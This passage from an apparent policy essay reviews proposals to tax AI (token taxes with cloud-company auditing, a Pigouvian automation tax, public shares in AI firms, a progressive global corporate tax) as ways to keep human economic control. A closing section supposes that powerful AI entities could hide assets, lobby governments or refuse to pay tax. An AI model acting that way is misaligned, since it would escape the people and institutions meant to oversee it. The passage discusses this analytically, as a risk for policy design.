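An AI company could cheat by reporting too few tokens. For example, many models write hidden reasoning before they answer, which an auditor cannot see. The company could also secretly run a cheaper model than the one it claims to be selling. Irwin and colleagues would have cloud companies, which run the models on their computers, check the reports in up to three stages:

1. The cloud company compares the reported number of tokens with its own records, without looking inside the model.
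2. If that does not settle the matter, it charges for the average number of tokens that a model of this type uses. Irwin and colleagues borrow this method from Norway.
3. If that fails too, outside auditors examine how the model produced its text.

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two stages are still unsolved technical problems, so for now the tax would have to rely on the third. That stage is hard to write into law because companies want to protect their intellectual property. None of the stages covers companies that run freely available models on their own machines. To find them, Irwin and colleagues suggest an international registry of advanced chips. Some developers, such as Google, also own the cloud service that would check them.

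Governments could instead tax the number of calculations that a model performs. Irwin and colleagues concede that this might be easier to audit but consider it a worse measure of the work that AI replaces. If a developer halves the calculations a model needs to write the same website code, the tax halves even though the code replaces just as much human work, whereas a tax on tokens would stay the same.

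Korinek and Lockwood raise a different objection, that a tax on computing power discourages companies from building data centres, and would therefore mostly save the tax for the second stage. For someone who wants to slow the transfer of control, this effect is a reason to support the tax.

The token tax proposed by Irwin and colleagues would do much less to slow that transfer, because it would exempt AI that one business sells to another. If a bank replaces its call centre with a chatbot bought from a supplier, neither company pays the tax. The exemption avoids discouraging investment, but it also covers many cases where AI takes over people's jobs.

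Countries with leading AI companies might also block the tax. When European countries taxed digital services, most of the large companies affected were American, and the United States threatened retaliatory tariffs. Irwin and colleagues think a coalition with a large market, such as the European Union, could resist such pressure better than a single country.

### A tax on automation

A token tax mainly raises revenue, whereas *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) proposes a tax meant to change what companies do. The paper argues that competing companies will automate so much that they hurt themselves as well as their workers. Each company keeps everything it saves by replacing a worker, but all of them lose sales when that worker has less to spend.

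In one set of the paper's illustrative values, converted into dollars, seven firms pay workers $100 per task, and AI can do the task for $30, so automating it saves $70. A displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost wage from a new job or benefits. Workers spend half their income on what these firms sell, so each automated task reduces the seven firms' combined sales by $35. The firm that automated the task loses only a seventh of that, or $5.

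A firm also has to pay to fit AI into its work. Suppose this costs almost nothing for the easiest task and rises steadily to $100 for the hardest. Each firm automates every task it can convert for less than $65, which is 65% of them. If the firms decided together, they would stop at $35 and automate 35%. Automation would then raise their profits by an average of about $6.10 per task, including tasks people still do, compared with about $1.60 at 65%.

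A Pigouvian tax of $30 per automated task would make each firm pay for the sales it costs the other six. Every firm would then choose to automate 35%. In general, if each automated task costs *N* firms a total of *ℓ* in sales, the right tax is

*ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*).

The tax is zero with only one firm, because that firm bears the whole loss, and it rises with the number of firms. Competition, which is supposed to protect people in a multipolar world, therefore makes this problem worse. More productive AI also makes it worse, because each firm automates more, hoping to take customers from its rivals, and none succeeds when all do the same.

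Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that other popular policies do not solve the problem:

- A tax on profits leaves automation unchanged, because the choice that earns a firm most before the tax also earns it most afterwards.
- A basic income raises a firm's sales by the same amount whether or not it automates.
- Retraining and profit-sharing leave displaced workers with more to spend, which reduces the excess automation but usually does not eliminate it.
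- A voluntary agreement among firms fails because each firm gains by breaking it.

The claim that only a Pigouvian tax works depends heavily on the model, which has one industry and one period. In the basic version, owners spend none of their profits in the industry, so the money that workers lose disappears from it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that the problem shrinks if owners spend more there. In a real economy, owners might also invest the money, and central banks could lower interest rates to support demand. If displaced workers found better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little and should receive a subsidy. The paper accepts that layoffs are not yet large enough to make this effect easy to detect, and warns that a country that introduced the tax alone might drive automation abroad.

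Even if the model is right, its tax corrects for lost sales, not lost human influence. A company would pay the same $30 tax for automating a routine task as for replacing the last person who could stop its AI systems from making a dangerous decision. A Pigouvian tax on lost control would need a price for that loss, which nobody knows how to calculate. A law that requires human review of certain decisions seems better suited to that harm.

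### Owning part of the companies

Governments could also collect taxes from AI companies in shares instead of money. Faivre and Cen describe a bill by US senator Bernie Sanders that would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, to start a public investment fund. They also cite the legal scholars Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who argue for similar taxes that would make the public a part-owner of companies that develop generative AI.

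Suppose a company with 95 million shares pays a tax by issuing 5 million more to a public fund, instead of paying cash. The fund then owns 5% of the company. If the company reinvests its whole surplus, the fund's shares should become more valuable, so the public gains from money that a tax on profits would miss. But the fund can give people an income only if the company pays dividends or the fund sells some of its shares. The fund's share of the votes also shrinks if the company later issues more shares to others. Issuing another 100 million would reduce the fund's stake to 2.5%.

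Korinek and Lockwood see public ownership as a form of insurance. If AI disappoints, the public fund earns little, but people still have wages that governments can tax. If AI replaces most workers, the fund's income grows as tax revenue from wages shrinks. Korinek discloses an unpaid position on an Anthropic advisory council, which had no role in the analysis.

The two economists also discuss *universal basic capital*, which gives shares to individuals rather than to a state fund. A government would find it harder to divert individual holdings to its own purposes, though people who needed money might sell them early. Under a *windfall clause*, a company promises to share its profits if they become exceptionally large. This requires no new tax, but it depends on companies choosing to make the promise.

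Publicly owned shares in AI companies help people keep control only if the shares carry votes and someone casts those votes independently of management. The shares could also weaken control, because a government that relies on dividends from AI companies has a reason not to restrain those companies.

### A higher tax on the largest companies

A government that does not want to own companies could tax the most profitable ones at a higher rate. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* suggests that a company with $100 billion in profits might pay over 30% and a small business 20%. If one country did this alone, large companies would probably move their profits elsewhere. Windfall Trust therefore proposes building on a two-part international plan from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

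The first part lets countries tax some of the profits that large companies earn from customers there. Suppose a company has sales of $100 billion and profits of $30 billion. The plan leaves out the first $10 billion of profit, which is 10% of sales, and divides a quarter of the remaining $20 billion among the countries where the company's customers are. A country where the company makes a tenth of its sales could then tax $0.5 billion. The second part sets a minimum tax rate of 15% for companies with annual revenue of at least €750 million. Windfall Trust suggests gradually increasing the share divided among countries from a quarter to up to half, and raising the minimum rate, perhaps to 25%.

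Over 140 countries once committed to the OECD plan, but the first part has stalled, mainly because of American objections. The second part is going ahead but does not apply to American multinationals, which include most of the leading AI companies. Companies could also split into smaller ones to avoid the higher rates. Because the tax falls on profits, it would collect little from an AI-run company that reinvested nearly everything it earned.

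### Can people collect a tax from AI systems that have more power than they do?

To tax a company, a state has to find out what the company owns, decide what it owes and make it pay. People then benefit only if the state spends the money on them. A tax may therefore depend on the same power it is supposed to preserve.

In the second stage of Korinek and Lockwood's model, an AI entity owns all the capital but never hides its assets, lobbies the government or refuses to pay tax. If its capital grew from 100 to 120 in a year, it would hand over about 5 to people who no longer produce anything it needs. A government that could enforce this payment would already have a great deal of power over the entity. The model can help choose a tax rate, but it gives no reason to expect that anyone could collect the tax.

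The objection is weaker in the first stage, when people still own the companies and run the tax offices. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that even then, a government that depends on taxes from AI companies may have less reason to serve its citizens.

The best reply is that governments should start early, while they can still enforce what they decide. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that a public stake acquired now could provide an "institutional basis" for sharing the gains later, when AI systems are more autonomous. Irwin and colleagues likewise want governments to pass token taxes before they lose the incentive to do so. Abolishing a payment that millions of people already receive is harder than preventing a new one, because all of them would notice if it stopped. Public shares may last even longer, since a company that cancelled them would alarm its other shareholders. This argument resembles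 Assadi's argument for property rights and shares its weakness, which is that the other shareholders might not worry if the company clearly singled out the public's shares.

Some taxes are also more useful early on. Korinek and Lockwood cite research by Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz on taxing technology that replaces workers. Such a tax can encourage companies to develop tools that make workers more productive rather than replace them, but it stops working once labour has lost most of its value.

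But some supporters of these policies want to delay them. To protect innovation, Irwin and colleagues suggest phasing in the token tax only once AI profits have reached "transformative levels". A government could pass the law now and delay the tax, but legislators could then repeal it during the years when AI companies were gaining the most influence over them. A small tax that started immediately would at least give officials practice in measuring AI use and collecting the money.

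Public opinion is another obstacle. The Center for Shared AI Prosperity polled about 56,000 Americans on 79 policies, and Clark lists the three highest and the three lowest scores:

| Most popular | Score | Least popular | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| More apprenticeships | +66 | US sovereign wealth fund | −51 |
| Severance pay for workers whose jobs companies automate | +63 | Tax on distributed profits | −33 |
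| Job training for particular industries | +60 | Universal basic income | −33 |

Clark does not explain how the Center calculated the scores, so it is safest to read them as a ranking. Two of the three most popular policies prepare people for jobs, so they would help little if AI did nearly all the work. Two of the least popular, a wealth fund and a basic income, would still give people an income in that case. Severance pay is more promising than it may seem because, in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, it reduces excess automation without a new tax, by making each layoff more expensive and leaving the worker with more to spend.

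Early claims on AI income would protect people better if they also helped people enforce those claims. A fund that only pays an income would leave its recipients dependent on whoever runs the companies. If part of the money paid for inspectors who could check an AI-run company's accounts without relying on that company's systems, the state would have a better chance of later collecting what it was owed.
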